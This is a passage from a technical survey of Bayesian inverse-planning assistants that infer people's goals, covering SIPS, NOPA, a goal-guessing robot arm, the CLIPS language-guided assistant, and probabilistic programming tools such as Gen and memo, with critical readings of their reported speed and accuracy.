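All four simulated players match the real player's first two moves, so the weights stay equal and the program does no further planning. At the junction, B and D have reached the end of their plans, so the program runs two short searches. D's search favours squares nearer the blue gem and stops before it finds the second door. The real player then steps right, as only D predicted. The other weights in the table use the paper's assumption that the observer's position measurements have a standard deviation of a quarter of a square.

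The effective number of particles, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, has fallen from 4 to 1. In the paper's speed tests, the program resampled when this number dropped below a quarter of the total. If the threshold here is a half, the program resamples and gets four copies of D. The real player unlocks the first door on the right and gets stuck. D's short-sighted plan led to the same place, so blue remains the inferred goal, and an assistant could bring another key. In a similar maze in the paper, plan recognition could not find a complete plan and went back to giving all three gems the same probability.

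Resampling has also removed every red particle. If the player had turned round after one step and gone left, all four copies of D would have been wrong, and there would have been no red particle to gain weight. Rejuvenation could then reintroduce red particles.

### How SIPS did in 2020

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on the gem mazes and three other tasks. In one, a taxi carries a passenger across a small grid. In another, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The largest task has about 10³⁰ states and 20 possible attacks on a group of computer servers.

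The main baseline was a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal by value iteration. Most tasks had too many states to update them all, so the program updated randomly chosen states, 250,000 times in every task except the taxi. The table shows the average time per observed action, including start-up, and how often each method ranked the true goal first when the player was three-quarters of the way through.

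| Task | SIPS: time | Baseline: time | SIPS: correct | Baseline: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and gems | 0.86 s | 154 s | 74% | 33% |
| Block words | 4.15 s | 63.6 s | 91% | 56% |
| Server attacks | 28 s | 1,069 s | 87% | 5% |
| Taxi | 2.55 s | 0.16 s | 67% | 92% |

The baseline's accuracy of 33% with three gems and 5% with 20 attacks is no better than guessing. SIPS was faster in those two tasks, but the baseline had not found an answer, and its running time depended on when the researchers stopped it. The programs also ran on different computers and in different programming languages. The number of states each method visited is a fairer measure, and SIPS still did much better, visiting 2,099 states in the mazes against the baseline's 250,000. But in the taxi task, which is small enough for value iteration to finish, the baseline was faster and more accurate.

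The paper's supplement also compares SIPS with a version of Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition, which did find answers. It took between 2 and 12 times as long per action as SIPS. At the three-quarter point, it was at least as accurate as SIPS in every task, and usually more accurate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that SIPS has its main advantage when the player can make a mistake that cannot be undone, which most of these tasks don't allow.

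Halfway through the suboptimal server attacks, SIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Probabilities with that average can vary so much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. SIPS was therefore almost certain every time, and wrong about one time in five. An assistant that relied on these probabilities would hardly ever ask a question, even when it was wrong. The speed tests ran without rejuvenation, so SIPS could not recover a goal that had lost all its particles.

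Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared SIPS with people's judgements in a pilot study. Eight people (five according to the supplement) watched ten players move through the mazes and rated the likely goals every six steps. Six of the ten players took a poor route or got stuck. The people's ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS's and 0.51 with the baseline's, even though this version of the baseline was given the test paths in advance and could concentrate on the relevant states. When one player turned back to fetch a second key, the ratings from people and SIPS shifted towards another gem, while the baseline still gave the first gem a high probability.

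These human-like results depended on rejuvenation, and the published examples used 30 particles per goal, while the speed tests used 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that rejuvenation is hard to tune and can slow the program down, so the times in the table don't apply to the version that matched people best.

The researchers also tested SIPS on behaviour that its human model did not generate. When five people played both games, SIPS ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in the word game. With simulated players that matched its assumptions, the figures were 73% and 87%. Its score in the gem game fell to 58% when the simulated players were Boltzmann-rational. Its lowest score with players that didn't match its assumptions was 43%, for simulated players in the word game who judged their progress only by counting unfinished parts of the goal. But these players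 acted so erratically that SIPS scored just 37% even when it assumed the right kind of player.

### From seconds to milliseconds

In 2020, SIPS was too slow to help anyone in its largest task, where it needed over six minutes to start and then 6.6 seconds for each action. In a later research statement, Zhi-Xuan reports that SIPS can process 10 to 75 actions per second on one processor and takes 13.3 milliseconds per step in a gem maze. Zhi-Xuan cites the 2020 paper for the speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times claimed in the grant proposal.

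The average times in the 2020 paper don't support such a broad claim. SIPS was 179 times faster than the baseline in the gem mazes, but only 38 times faster on server attacks and 15 times faster on block words, and it was slower in the taxi task. It was about 1,000 times faster only in start-up time for the gem mazes, where it took 3.3 seconds and the baseline took 3,326.

The higher speed in actions per second has a different explanation. The doctoral thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) attributes "faster-than-real-time speed" to combining fast planners with sequential Monte Carlo. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the newer version plans. The program keeps an estimate of the distance from each situation to the goal. After each action, it searches a limited number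 of situations near the player's current position and corrects their estimates. The next search starts from the corrected estimates, so the program reuses earlier work.

For G goals, a budget of B search steps and T observed actions, the amount of computation is proportional to G × B × T. With 20 goals, a budget of 100 and ten actions, that is 20,000 steps. The designer fixes the budget, so the total stays small however large the task is. A small budget can give poor estimates, and in the 2024 tests accuracy generally rose with the budget.

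The new search is deterministic, so the program can simulate each goal once instead of sampling ten or more plans for it. The randomness is again in the person's actions, which follow the Boltzmann rule with estimated costs instead of exact ones. The newer model therefore still assumes limited planning, as the 2020 paper did, but no longer assumes that people's errors lie in their plans. PDDL.jl, the underlying planning library, had also gained a compiler by then, which probably made each search step faster.

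### Guessing goals instead of listing them

Even at this speed, the amount of computation grows with the number of goals. If the meal could use any subset of 20 items, the program would still have to simulate about a million people. The 2024 paper proposes that observers consider only a few likely goals, which they think of based on what someone has already done. For example, they might think of tea after seeing someone boil a kettle.

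Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this with the word game, this time without a list of words. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities in each round. Their program proposes words by completing the letters already stacked, using a simple model of which letters tend to follow one another. If the stacked blocks spell "ink", it may propose "pink". It then simulates someone spelling that word and checks whether they would have made the moves so far. If the player next puts a T on top of the P, "pink" loses most of its weight, because the P is now harder to reach.

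The letter model proposes some words more often than others, and the program has to correct for this. It divides each new particle's weight by the probability of proposing that word:

weight = P(goal, plans and actions) / Q(goal)

Suppose the letter model proposes "pink" with probability 0.6 and "link" with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the words are equally common and explain the moves equally well. Over many samples, "pink" comes up six times as often, but each "pink" sample has a sixth of the weight of a "link" sample, so the two words end up equally probable.

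After each action, the program proposes N new words, updates the old ones, and resamples the whole collection down to N. The table shows the results with the faster of two search settings. Accuracy is the average probability the method assigned to the true word, and the last column is the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Particles | Time per action | Accuracy | Variation between runs |
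|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | – | 7.31 s | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 2 | 0.08 s | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 20 | 0.44 s | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Open-ended SIPS | 50 | 0.95 s | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Letter model only | 20 | 0.001 s | 0.147 | 0.052 |

In the research statement, Zhi-Xuan writes that the method matches exact inference over as many as 800 goals and takes as little as 0.08 seconds per action. Both figures are correct, but the 0.08 seconds is for two particles, which can represent at most two goals at a time. With so few particles, the method does well on average, but its belief on any one run may be far off. An assistant deciding whether to act or ask would do better with 20 or 50 particles, which still take less than a second.

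The method can also miss an unusual goal. In one round the word was "chump", and the early moves suggested "jump" or "hump". Exact inference gave "chump" a noticeable probability by the tenth move. The two-particle version of SIPS and most human participants didn't arrive at it until the twelfth and last move. This similarity makes SIPS a better model of people, which was the paper's main purpose, but the delay is a drawback in an assistant.

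One hundred people each played some of the 16 rounds. Across all the rounds, their guesses overlapped slightly more with those of SIPS with two particles (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with those of exact inference (0.31). The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by only 0.44. People also did better than the letter model in rounds where some completions made no sense given the moves, which suggests they were thinking about the player's plans as well as the letters.

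### A helper in a virtual home

SIPS only infers goals. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) combines learned proposals with a planner that decides how to help. Its assistant works in a simulated apartment, where someone may be setting a table, loading a dishwasher, stocking a fridge, preparing a meal or getting snacks. These tasks vary in their objects, quantities and places, which makes 661 possible goals.

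A neural network compares the apartment's current state with its state at the start and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps, and the program discards the goal if the person does something that is not in the predicted plan. This test is as strict as Ramírez and Geffner's first one, but a wrongly discarded goal can return because the program draws 20 new goals whenever it runs out or reaches the end of the 15 steps. The network's input does not show who moved an object, so the assistant's own help could count as evidence for the goal it guessed. The check against predicted plans avoids this problem because it uses only the person's actions.

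To choose how to help, the assistant scores small subgoals, such as having a plate on the kitchen table:

score = p × (steps saved) − (assistant's steps) − 5 × (added disturbance)

Here p is the share of the 20 guesses that include the subgoal, and the steps saved are the person's steps minus the assistant's, or zero if the assistant would be slower. The last term measures how much more the apartment would differ from its original state, and this example leaves it out. Suppose the plates go on the kitchen table in half of the guesses and on the coffee table in the other half. Taking a plate to the kitchen table would need 30 steps from the person and 12 from the assistant, so it scores 0.5 × 18 − 12 = −3. In all the guesses, the person holds a plate at some point. If getting one would take the person 15 steps and the assistant can hand one over in 6, handing it over scores 9 − 6 = 3, and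 the assistant does so. An object that is already in place scores 0, so the assistant waits when nothing scores higher.

The assistant handles uncertainty by looking for help that would be useful under most of its guesses about the goal. It cannot ask questions, and its formula doesn't include the value of information. In 100 test tasks in apartments the network had not seen in training, the assistant shortened the work more than any baseline, including one that planned for the single most likely goal. Removing the check against predicted plans made it significantly less helpful. The full assistant's advantage over planning for one goal was larger when the network had learned from 300 examples instead of 6,000, because the network's top guess was then less reliable.

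Puig and colleagues also ran 40 trials with ten human players, each working alone or with one of three assistants. The ranking of the assistants stayed the same, and NOPA's results with people didn't differ significantly from its results with a simulated partner. They measured the benefit in game steps, not seconds, so the trials don't show whether the assistant would keep up with someone in a real kitchen.

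### A robot arm without a list of goals

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test on a real robot. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm could help only with objects on a fixed list, but here a language model proposes goals such as "open the oven" from a description of the scene. The program treats each goal as a particle, and it keeps collecting proposals until at most 5% of them are goals that have come up only once. With 40 proposals, it would stop if at most two goals had come up only once.

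Each goal's starting weight is its share of the language model's proposals. Unlike open-ended SIPS, the program doesn't divide by the probability of proposing a goal, so the goal proposed most often starts out as the most likely. The user's joystick movements then raise the weight of goals that call for moving in the same direction next. No weight can exceed 0.95. If the user steers away from every proposed goal, the robot stops helping and the language model gets feedback that its proposals were wrong.

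The robot helps only when one goal has a probability above 0.8, and then contributes only a tenth of the movement. Javdani and colleagues had already developed a faster method than this cautious approach, but users did not always prefer it. Twelve people from a university campus used the arm for household tasks such as opening a cabinet. They completed about as many tasks as with the joystick alone and took about as long, but spent less of that time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system to the joystick alone and to two other assistants. One of those assistants predicted a single goal and then took over, and users complained that it kept interrupting them with the wrong goal.

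In one scene the robot began with no prepared skills, so users had to steer it through the whole task on their first attempt. The language model then wrote control code based on what the user had done, and by the third attempt everyone finished within the 90-second limit. Fu and colleagues put printed markers on the objects to keep vision errors from affecting the comparison, so the robot had to guess what people wanted to do with things it could already identify.

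## Programming languages and libraries for building models of people

Zhi-Xuan's third reason why so few people have built rational assistants is that programmers lacked convenient software. The Lumière group had to invent a language to describe what Excel users were doing. Builders of later systems often still had to write four things for each new model: a simulator to work out what each action does to the world, a planner to find good actions for each goal, an inference algorithm to search for the goals that best explain what the person did, and bookkeeping code to track the model's random choices and multiply the right probabilities together.

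For the tea-or-coffee example, a program written by hand might look like this:

```
for each goal in [tea, coffee]:
    for each step in [kettle, grinder]:
        value[step] = -steps_to_finish(goal, starting with step)
    total = exp(value[kettle]) + exp(value[grinder])
    likelihood = exp(value[kettle]) / total
    weight[goal] = 0.5 * likelihood
belief[tea] = weight[tea] / (weight[tea] + weight[coffee])
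```

The function steps_to_finish stands for the simulator and the planner, the loop over goals is the inference algorithm, and the rest is bookkeeping. The answer is 0.638, as before. A programmer who forgot to divide by the total would get 0.731 and could not tell from the output that it was wrong, because the probabilities of tea and coffee would still add up to 1.

### Short programs with generic inference

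A probabilistic programming language takes over the inference and the bookkeeping. The programmer writes code that makes random choices, as if simulating the person, and the language works out how probable each choice is given what the assistant has observed. In *Church* (2012), the online version of a 2008 paper that introduced one of these languages, Noah Goodman and colleagues observe that researchers usually wrote the inference for each new model by hand. Church came with generic methods that could run on any model written in it. In WebPPL, a later language that runs in a web browser, the kitchen example becomes:

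```
var value = {tea:    {kettle: -3, grinder: -5},
             coffee: {kettle: -4, grinder: -4}}

Infer({method: 'enumerate', model() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['tea', 'coffee'])
  var firstStep = Infer({method: 'enumerate', model() {
    var step = uniformDraw(['kettle', 'grinder'])
    factor(value[goal][step])
    return step
  }})
  observe(firstStep, 'kettle')
  return goal
}})
```

The inner `Infer` represents the person choosing a first step, and `factor` makes better steps exponentially more likely, as the Boltzmann rule requires. The outer `Infer` represents the assistant inferring the goal from the kettle. *Social cognition*, a chapter of an online textbook that uses WebPPL, recommends this nesting for modelling someone who thinks about another person's thinking. `Infer` also does the division that the programmer would otherwise have to write and might forget.

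However, the computer still has to do all the calculations. If the goal could be any subset of 20 items, this program would run the inner inference about a million times. A generic sampling method could try fewer goals, but it would waste most of its guesses because it picks them without using the person's actions. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, researchers were still complaining in June 2024 that such models could take weeks to write and days to run.

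This supports Zhi-Xuan's diagnosis, as does *Venture* (2014), which states that no existing probabilistic language was suitable for general use. But these sources come from people close to Zhi-Xuan who had new languages to promote. Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum supervised Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis. Both helped create Church, Mansinghka also helped create Venture, and Tenenbaum later helped create memo.

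### Using a planner without rewriting it

Good planners already existed, but a probabilistic language could not easily use them. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) used a type of path planner common in robotics. The planner picks random points on a map and grows a tree of obstacle-free paths towards them until one branch has a clear line to the goal, then shortens the path. A single run involves thousands of random choices. A program can run the planner easily, but Church and several similar languages also required the probability of a particular path, which would mean adding up the probabilities of every combination of choices that could produce it.

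The researchers arranged the calculation so that the unknown probability cancels. Their program moves at random between possible goals, much as PolicyWalk moves between reward functions. Each time it tries a new goal, it reruns the planner to get a new path. It then compares only how well the old and new paths fit the observed positions, and those probabilities are easy to compute. The planner could therefore remain a fast program written in C, and each of the three main examples needed fewer than 50 lines of probabilistic code.

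In one example, a simulated drone passed the lower opening of an enclosure, and the program inferred that it was probably heading somewhere outside. When the researchers closed that opening on the map, without changing the inference method, the same flight made a goal inside fairly plausible. To plot this result, they ran 480 separate searches of 1,000 steps each. Each step called the planner, for a total of 480,000 planning runs.

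The method worked poorly when the drone might first visit an unknown waypoint, because it guessed the waypoint blindly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 10,000 planner runs to suggest likely waypoints. With the network, the program made accurate guesses about the goal, taking a median of 115 milliseconds per guess. But they trained the network for only one map and starting point. They also had to write this version in their own Python library because Venture did not yet support it.

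### Programming the inference

The waypoint network helped because its designers knew which part of the model was hard to guess. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Inference* (Mansinghka, Schaechtle and colleagues, 2018) argues that languages limited to a few built-in inference methods are unsuitable for most potential applications. With programmable inference, the user writes the model as one program and the inference algorithm as another, and the system handles the bookkeeping between them.

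Gen is the system in which Zhi-Xuan later wrote SIPS. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) described it in a technical report, *Gen*, a year before the conference paper that introduced it more widely. Each run of a model in Gen produces a trace, a record of every random choice made. Gen provides basic operations on traces, such as creating one that agrees with the observations, or changing some of a trace's choices and calculating how much more or less probable the trace becomes.

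In the kitchen example, a trace in which the person wants tea and fetches the kettle has probability 0.5 × 0.881, or 0.44. Changing the goal to coffee lowers this to 0.25, a ratio of 0.57. An inference program could try to switch the goal at every step, always accepting a switch to tea and accepting a switch to coffee with probability 0.57. In the long run, it would spend 1 / (1 + 0.57), or 64%, of its time on tea, which matches the correct probability. The user decides which switches to try, and Gen calculates the ratios. For a larger problem, the user might try only goals near the person, as SIPS does when it rejuvenates its particles.

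In one of their tests, which involved finding patterns in a series of measurements over time, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared the amount of code with the running time:

| | Lines of code | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Venture | 60 | 107 ms |
| Gen | 100 | 8.4 ms |
| Gen, reusing earlier calculations | 230 | 5.0 ms |
| Written by hand in the Julia language | 440 | 6.2 ms |

For goal inference with the path planner, a thousand steps took 0.77 seconds in Gen and 2.57 seconds in Turing, another probabilistic language based on Julia. But Gen's faster time required a restricted version of its modelling language, which the system can compile into more efficient code. With the flexible version, Gen took 3.14 seconds, longer than Turing.

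Outside users have reported both Gen's flexibility and the extra work it requires. *Inferring Signaling Pathways with Probabilistic Programming* (2020), a biology paper, used Gen because it allowed the team to start with simple prototypes and improve them, but notes that users must design their own inference procedure. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) calls programmable inference Gen's biggest strength and warns that beginners can find it challenging.

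SMCP3, a method that Zhi-Xuan helped develop in 2023, removes some of this burden for particle filters. Open-ended SIPS divides the weight of each guessed word by the probability of proposing it. That probability is hard to compute when a program can reach the same word by several routes. Suppose the program proposes "pink" with probability 0.3 by completing the letters already stacked and with probability 0.1 by picking from a list of common words. The right divisor is the total, 0.4. With thousands of possible routes, the program could not compute the total in time.

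With SMCP3, the designer writes a second program that takes the finished word and samples a route that could have led to it. The system multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that this program assigns to the route taken, then divides by the probability of taking that route and proposing the word. If the second program gives each route a probability of 0.5, a "pink" from the letters gets a factor of 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.67, and a "pink" from the list gets 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. These factors average out correctly over many samples, since 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. A poor second program makes the weights vary more but does not bias them, provided it gives every route a nonzero probability. Zhi-Xuan built a library for Gen, GenParticleFilters.jl, that automates this arithmetic, so a designer can try a new way of inferring goals without deriving the weights again.

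### A planning library for other programs

The 2017 path planner only handled movement. For tasks such as cooking, planning researchers describe the world in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A rule for picking things up in a kitchen could read:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x - item)
  :precondition (and (on-shelf ?x) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (on-shelf ?x))
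               (not (hand-empty))))
```

This one rule covers every item in the kitchen, so the designer never has to list the states. Many planners can read PDDL, but most software for it belongs to a particular planning system and is hard to use inside a larger program (Zhi-Xuan, 2022, *PDDL.jl*). SIPS needs a planner that it can interrupt and restart from a new situation.

PDDL.jl gives other programs direct access to the basic operations, such as listing the possible actions, carrying one out or checking whether a fact is true. It can interpret a PDDL description, which helps with debugging, or compile it into faster code. A separate library, SymbolicPlanners.jl, supplies the search algorithms.

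Zhi-Xuan reports speeds up to 36 times those of two other planners, Pyperplan and ENHSP, and within a factor of ten of Fast Downward, a leading planner. The library's documentation, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces in Ecosyste.ms' *SymbolicPlanners*, gives ranges from February 2022:

| Compared with | Speed of Zhi-Xuan's planner |
|---|---|
| Pyperplan | 10 to 50 times as fast |
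| ENHSP, on tasks with numerical quantities | 0.7 to 36 times as fast |
| Fast Downward | 0.1 to 1.2 times as fast |

The planner was slower than ENHSP on some tasks and up to ten times slower than Fast Downward. All the programs used the same search method, so the test measures how quickly each one runs a given search, not how well it does with its own best method. The figures also exclude Julia's compilation time, which matters if an assistant has to start quickly on a new task. A modest loss of speed is reasonable for SIPS because it gets a planner it can interrupt.

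### Running many guesses at once

Two newer tools speed up inference by using graphics processors, which can perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Both rely on JAX, a Google library that compiles array calculations for these processors. One of them, GenJAX, brings Gen's programmable inference to JAX. Its compiler can turn code for one particle into code that updates an array of particles together. This suits a filter that simulates many possible people, although guesses that need searches of very different lengths are harder to run in parallel.

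memo specialises in reasoning about reasoning. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, designed it because programmers found such models confusing to write and slow to run. Instead of general instructions for random variables, memo has words for what people think, choose and observe. In the notation that Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, use, the kitchen example becomes:

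```
helper: thinks[
  cook: chooses(goal in Goals, wpp=1),
  cook: chooses(step in Steps, wpp=exp(value(goal, step)))
]
helper: observes cook.step is {Kettle}
return E[ helper[ Pr[cook.goal == {Tea}] ] ]
```

Here "wpp" means "with probability proportional to". memo prevents a common mistake by keeping the cook's choices separate from the helper's beliefs about them. Suppose the helper must now fetch tea leaves or coffee beans and values a correct guess at 10. In WebPPL, a programmer might draw the cook's goal and the helper's choice at random, then use factor to favour runs in which they match. This program would give a 99.995% chance that the helper fetches the right thing, because it wrongly lets the helper's choice depend on the cook's actual goal, which the helper cannot observe. The true figure is about 62%, because the helper only knows that tea has a probability of 0.638.

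Chandra and colleagues demonstrate the same bug with two people trying to meet at a bar. memo rejects the faulty version because the person choosing a bar doesn't know where the other one is and has to average over the possible locations. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) found related errors in published work. In one model of a chase, the person fleeing could always avoid the pursuer, although the best real strategy would succeed only 55% of the time.

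memo gets its speed from listing every combination of possibilities in a table and filling in the entries in parallel. On its project page, memo's developers report programs a third as long as before and speed-ups of 3,000 times or more in some cases. In a tutorial, Chandra, Houlihan and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Building computational models of social cognition in memo*, put the typical speed-up at 100 to 1,000 times. The package description for memo adds that a POMDP solver takes 15 lines and runs as fast as a hand-optimised solver of 200. These are the developers' own comparisons, mostly with earlier tools that did not use graphics processors.

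memo's table has to fit in memory. A million possible meals fit easily, but if two people each have a million possible meals in mind, and each matters to the other's choice, the table needs about a trillion entries, or over 4 terabytes at four bytes each. memo's developers recommend Gen for particle filters, and Gen or WebPPL when nobody can list the possible goals in advance, so an assistant that has to guess goals as it goes along, like open-ended SIPS, still needs one of these harder tools.

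### Who uses the tools

memo has spread quickly among researchers who study how people think. MIT counts users at nine universities and lists courses at MIT and Dartmouth College, while Franke and Hawkins, in *Probabilities & Bayes rule (in memo)*, adapted teaching material to it. Chandra and colleagues' 2026 paper cites ten recent studies that used memo. Six of them have at least one of memo's creators among their authors, but the other four do not, which is good evidence of outside use for a language begun in 2024.

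The tools closest to SIPS have fewer users. In the conference talk *PDDL.jl*, Zhi-Xuan said the aim was for PDDL.jl to become for planning what PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, is for deep learning. Ecosyste.ms' *PDDL.jl* page lists 85 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) and no changes to the code for over a year. By an older count, Zhi-Xuan made 192 of the 204 contributions to SymbolicPlanners.jl. A company that built an assistant on SymbolicPlanners.jl would have to depend heavily on one person or maintain the library itself. Gen has a larger team, but the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project still warns on its *Gen* page that it is "rapidly evolving research software".

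Probabilistic programming is used more widely in other fields. *GenSBI* (2026) describes NumPyro, a probabilistic language, and BlackJAX, a library of sampling methods, as widely adopted in physics and statistics. Scientists in those fields typically estimate numerical quantities, and standard algorithms often do this well. They can also leave a calculation running overnight, whereas an assistant helping someone cook must respond while the person is still cooking.

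Zhi-Xuan lists only research programs as uses of GenParticleFilters.jl, and MIT's account of memo mentions universities but no products. Office 97, which was built without any of these tools, is still the most widely distributed product described so far.

### What the programmer still has to know

Tools are now largely available for building small models with a short list of goals. A student can write the tea-or-coffee model in a few lines and run it in a browser. Tenenbaum estimates that work that once took a year might take a week with memo. Someone building an assistant for a real kitchen must still combine and tune the parts that Gen, PDDL.jl and GenParticleFilters.jl supply.

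Much of the remaining work is in the model. In their tutorial, Chandra and colleagues write that a modeller needs to know decision theory, probability theory and planning algorithms, and also needs "folk wisdom" about what is practical to compute and which bugs to expect. Better languages reduce the need for this folk wisdom more than the need for the other knowledge. They would not have helped Microsoft's experts work out which problems Word users had or what words those users would choose.

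memo can reject a program in which the helper reads the cook's mind, but it will accept one that leaves out hot chocolate, or that gives the kettle a value of −3 when the real cook keeps it in the garage. Someone has to supply those facts, and researchers have begun to ask language models to do it.

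## Language models as parts of a Bayesian assistant

Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers goals only from what people do, although people who want help usually say something too. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced CLIPS, an assistant that infers goals from both actions and words. CLIPS uses a language model only to estimate how likely a person with a given plan is to say a given sentence. Later systems used language models for more tasks, including guessing the goals and choosing what to include in the model of the human.

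### Scoring a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, based on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. CLIPS uses only this probability, so the model never has to write anything.

The human model in CLIPS is a person who plans for both partners, carries out their own share and sometimes says part of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, the program works as follows:

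1. A planner finds a joint plan for the person and the assistant. The person follows it with Boltzmann-rational errors.
2. The program picks out the planned actions that people tend to mention, such as fetching an item, and combines up to three or four of them into short commands.
3. The language model reads 12 or 18 examples of commands paired with ordinary sentences. It then scores how likely the person's actual sentence is as a wording of each command.
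4. The program averages these scores over all the commands that the plan could have produced.

If u is the sentence, c a command and g the goal, the result is:

P(u | g) = sum over c of P(u | c) × P(c | g)

The program multiplies the language model's probability for the request under each goal by the probability of the person's actions under the same goal, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each goal is. "Can you get two glasses?" is an equally natural way to ask for wine glasses or water glasses, so the language model scores both about the same. If the person has just put wine on the table, the planner assigns that action a higher probability under the wine-glass goal, so the program selects wine glasses.

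Like the robot arm, CLIPS counts only the person's actions as evidence. If it also counted its own, it might infer from not having moved yet that the person had a goal they didn't need help with.

### Three plates and a request

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, someone puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. There are 12 possible goals, because the person may be laying one to four places, and each place may have a plate only, a plate and cutlery, or a plate, cutlery and a bowl.

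Suppose, for illustration, that someone laying three places is as likely to put out three plates as someone laying four, that someone laying two is 50 times less likely to, and that someone laying one is 2,500 times less likely to. Suppose also that a person asking for help is equally likely to name any combination of the kinds of item still missing. Someone laying three places without bowls could ask for forks, knives or both, so they ask for both with probability 1/3. Someone who also needs bowls has seven combinations to choose from, so they ask for just forks and knives with probability 1/7. The language model gives the sentence a negligible score for any command other than "fetch forks and knives".

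| Goal | Relative probability of the plates | Probability of the request | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates only, any number | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plates and cutlery for two | 0.02 | 1/3 | 0.01 |
| Plates and cutlery for three | 1 | 1/3 | 0.48 |
| Plates and cutlery for four | 1 | 1/7 | 0.21 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls for three | 1 | 1/7 | 0.21 |
| Plates, cutlery and bowls for four | 1 | 1/15 | 0.10 |

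The remaining goals have a combined probability of less than 0.01. If the plates were its only evidence, the program would give cutlery for three a probability of about 0.17, because the person might want only plates. If it had only the request, the probability would be 0.20, because the person might be laying one or two places.

The assistant uses the QMDP approximation, which averages the value of each action over all the goals, so it doesn't have to settle on one. Suppose that fetching a needed item saves the person one step and fetching an unneeded one wastes a step. The third fork is almost certainly needed, so fetching it has an expected value of 0.97. A fourth fork has only a 0.30 probability of being needed, so fetching it has an expected value of 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40. Fetching a bowl has about the same expected value as fetching a fourth fork. The assistant therefore brings three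 forks and three knives, then stops.

Averaging over possible goals can also keep more than one of them within reach. In one problem, a player asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue and green gems, and the other would leave the green gem out of reach. CLIPS infers that the player probably wants the blue gem, but it opens the door that leads to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the same belief and pursues it. That assistant opened the door that cuts off the green gem 66% of the time.

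### CLIPS, human judges and a 2023 language model

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for a two-player version of the gem game, each with four possible goals, and 25 for a simulated household, each with 6 to 12 possible goals. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a literal assistant that followed the instruction without considering the goal. One hundred people each judged 15 of the gem problems. The table shows the average probability given to the true goal and how much of the help chosen was correct.

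| | Gems: true goal | Gems: correct help | Household: true goal | Household: correct help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 0.63 | 87% |
| People | 0.67 | 83% | – | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 0.37 | 59% |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Literal assistant | – | 65% | – | 64% |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – |

The November 2023 preview of GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for text and images, did little better than guessing among four gems. But it had a harder task than CLIPS, which received an exact description of the map. GPT-4V had to find the keys and doors in a picture of the final moment, and it named keys that weren't there and missed which doors blocked which gems. It also didn't see the animation of the player's moves that the human judges saw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise consistent, and suggest that a language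 model might do much better with a written description of the map. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence of how well a 2023 model could read a diagram.

The comparison with the simpler versions of CLIPS is fairer, but the result depends on when the assistant stops updating its belief about the person's goal. In the main tests, each program fixed its belief after the instruction and then helped a simulated partner. In the gem game, the pair took 68% more steps with the actions-only assistant than with CLIPS. When the actions-only assistant kept updating its belief while it helped, the difference fell to 15% in the gem game and 3% in the household. Words are most useful early on, before the person's actions have made the goal clear. The simulated partner also followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS's human model assumes. Nobody used CLIPS to get help with a task of their own.

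### What the designers still had to supply

CLIPS works through every goal and every command, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge is feasible only for small problems. A speaker could form 793 commands of up to four actions from 12 actions worth mentioning, and 251,175 from 50. The program discards unlikely combinations, but its designers wrote the rules for doing so and decided which actions people would mention. On household tasks, the planner was sometimes slow, and it gave unstable estimates when the researchers limited its search. They replaced it with a hand-derived formula that counts the items and movements still needed.

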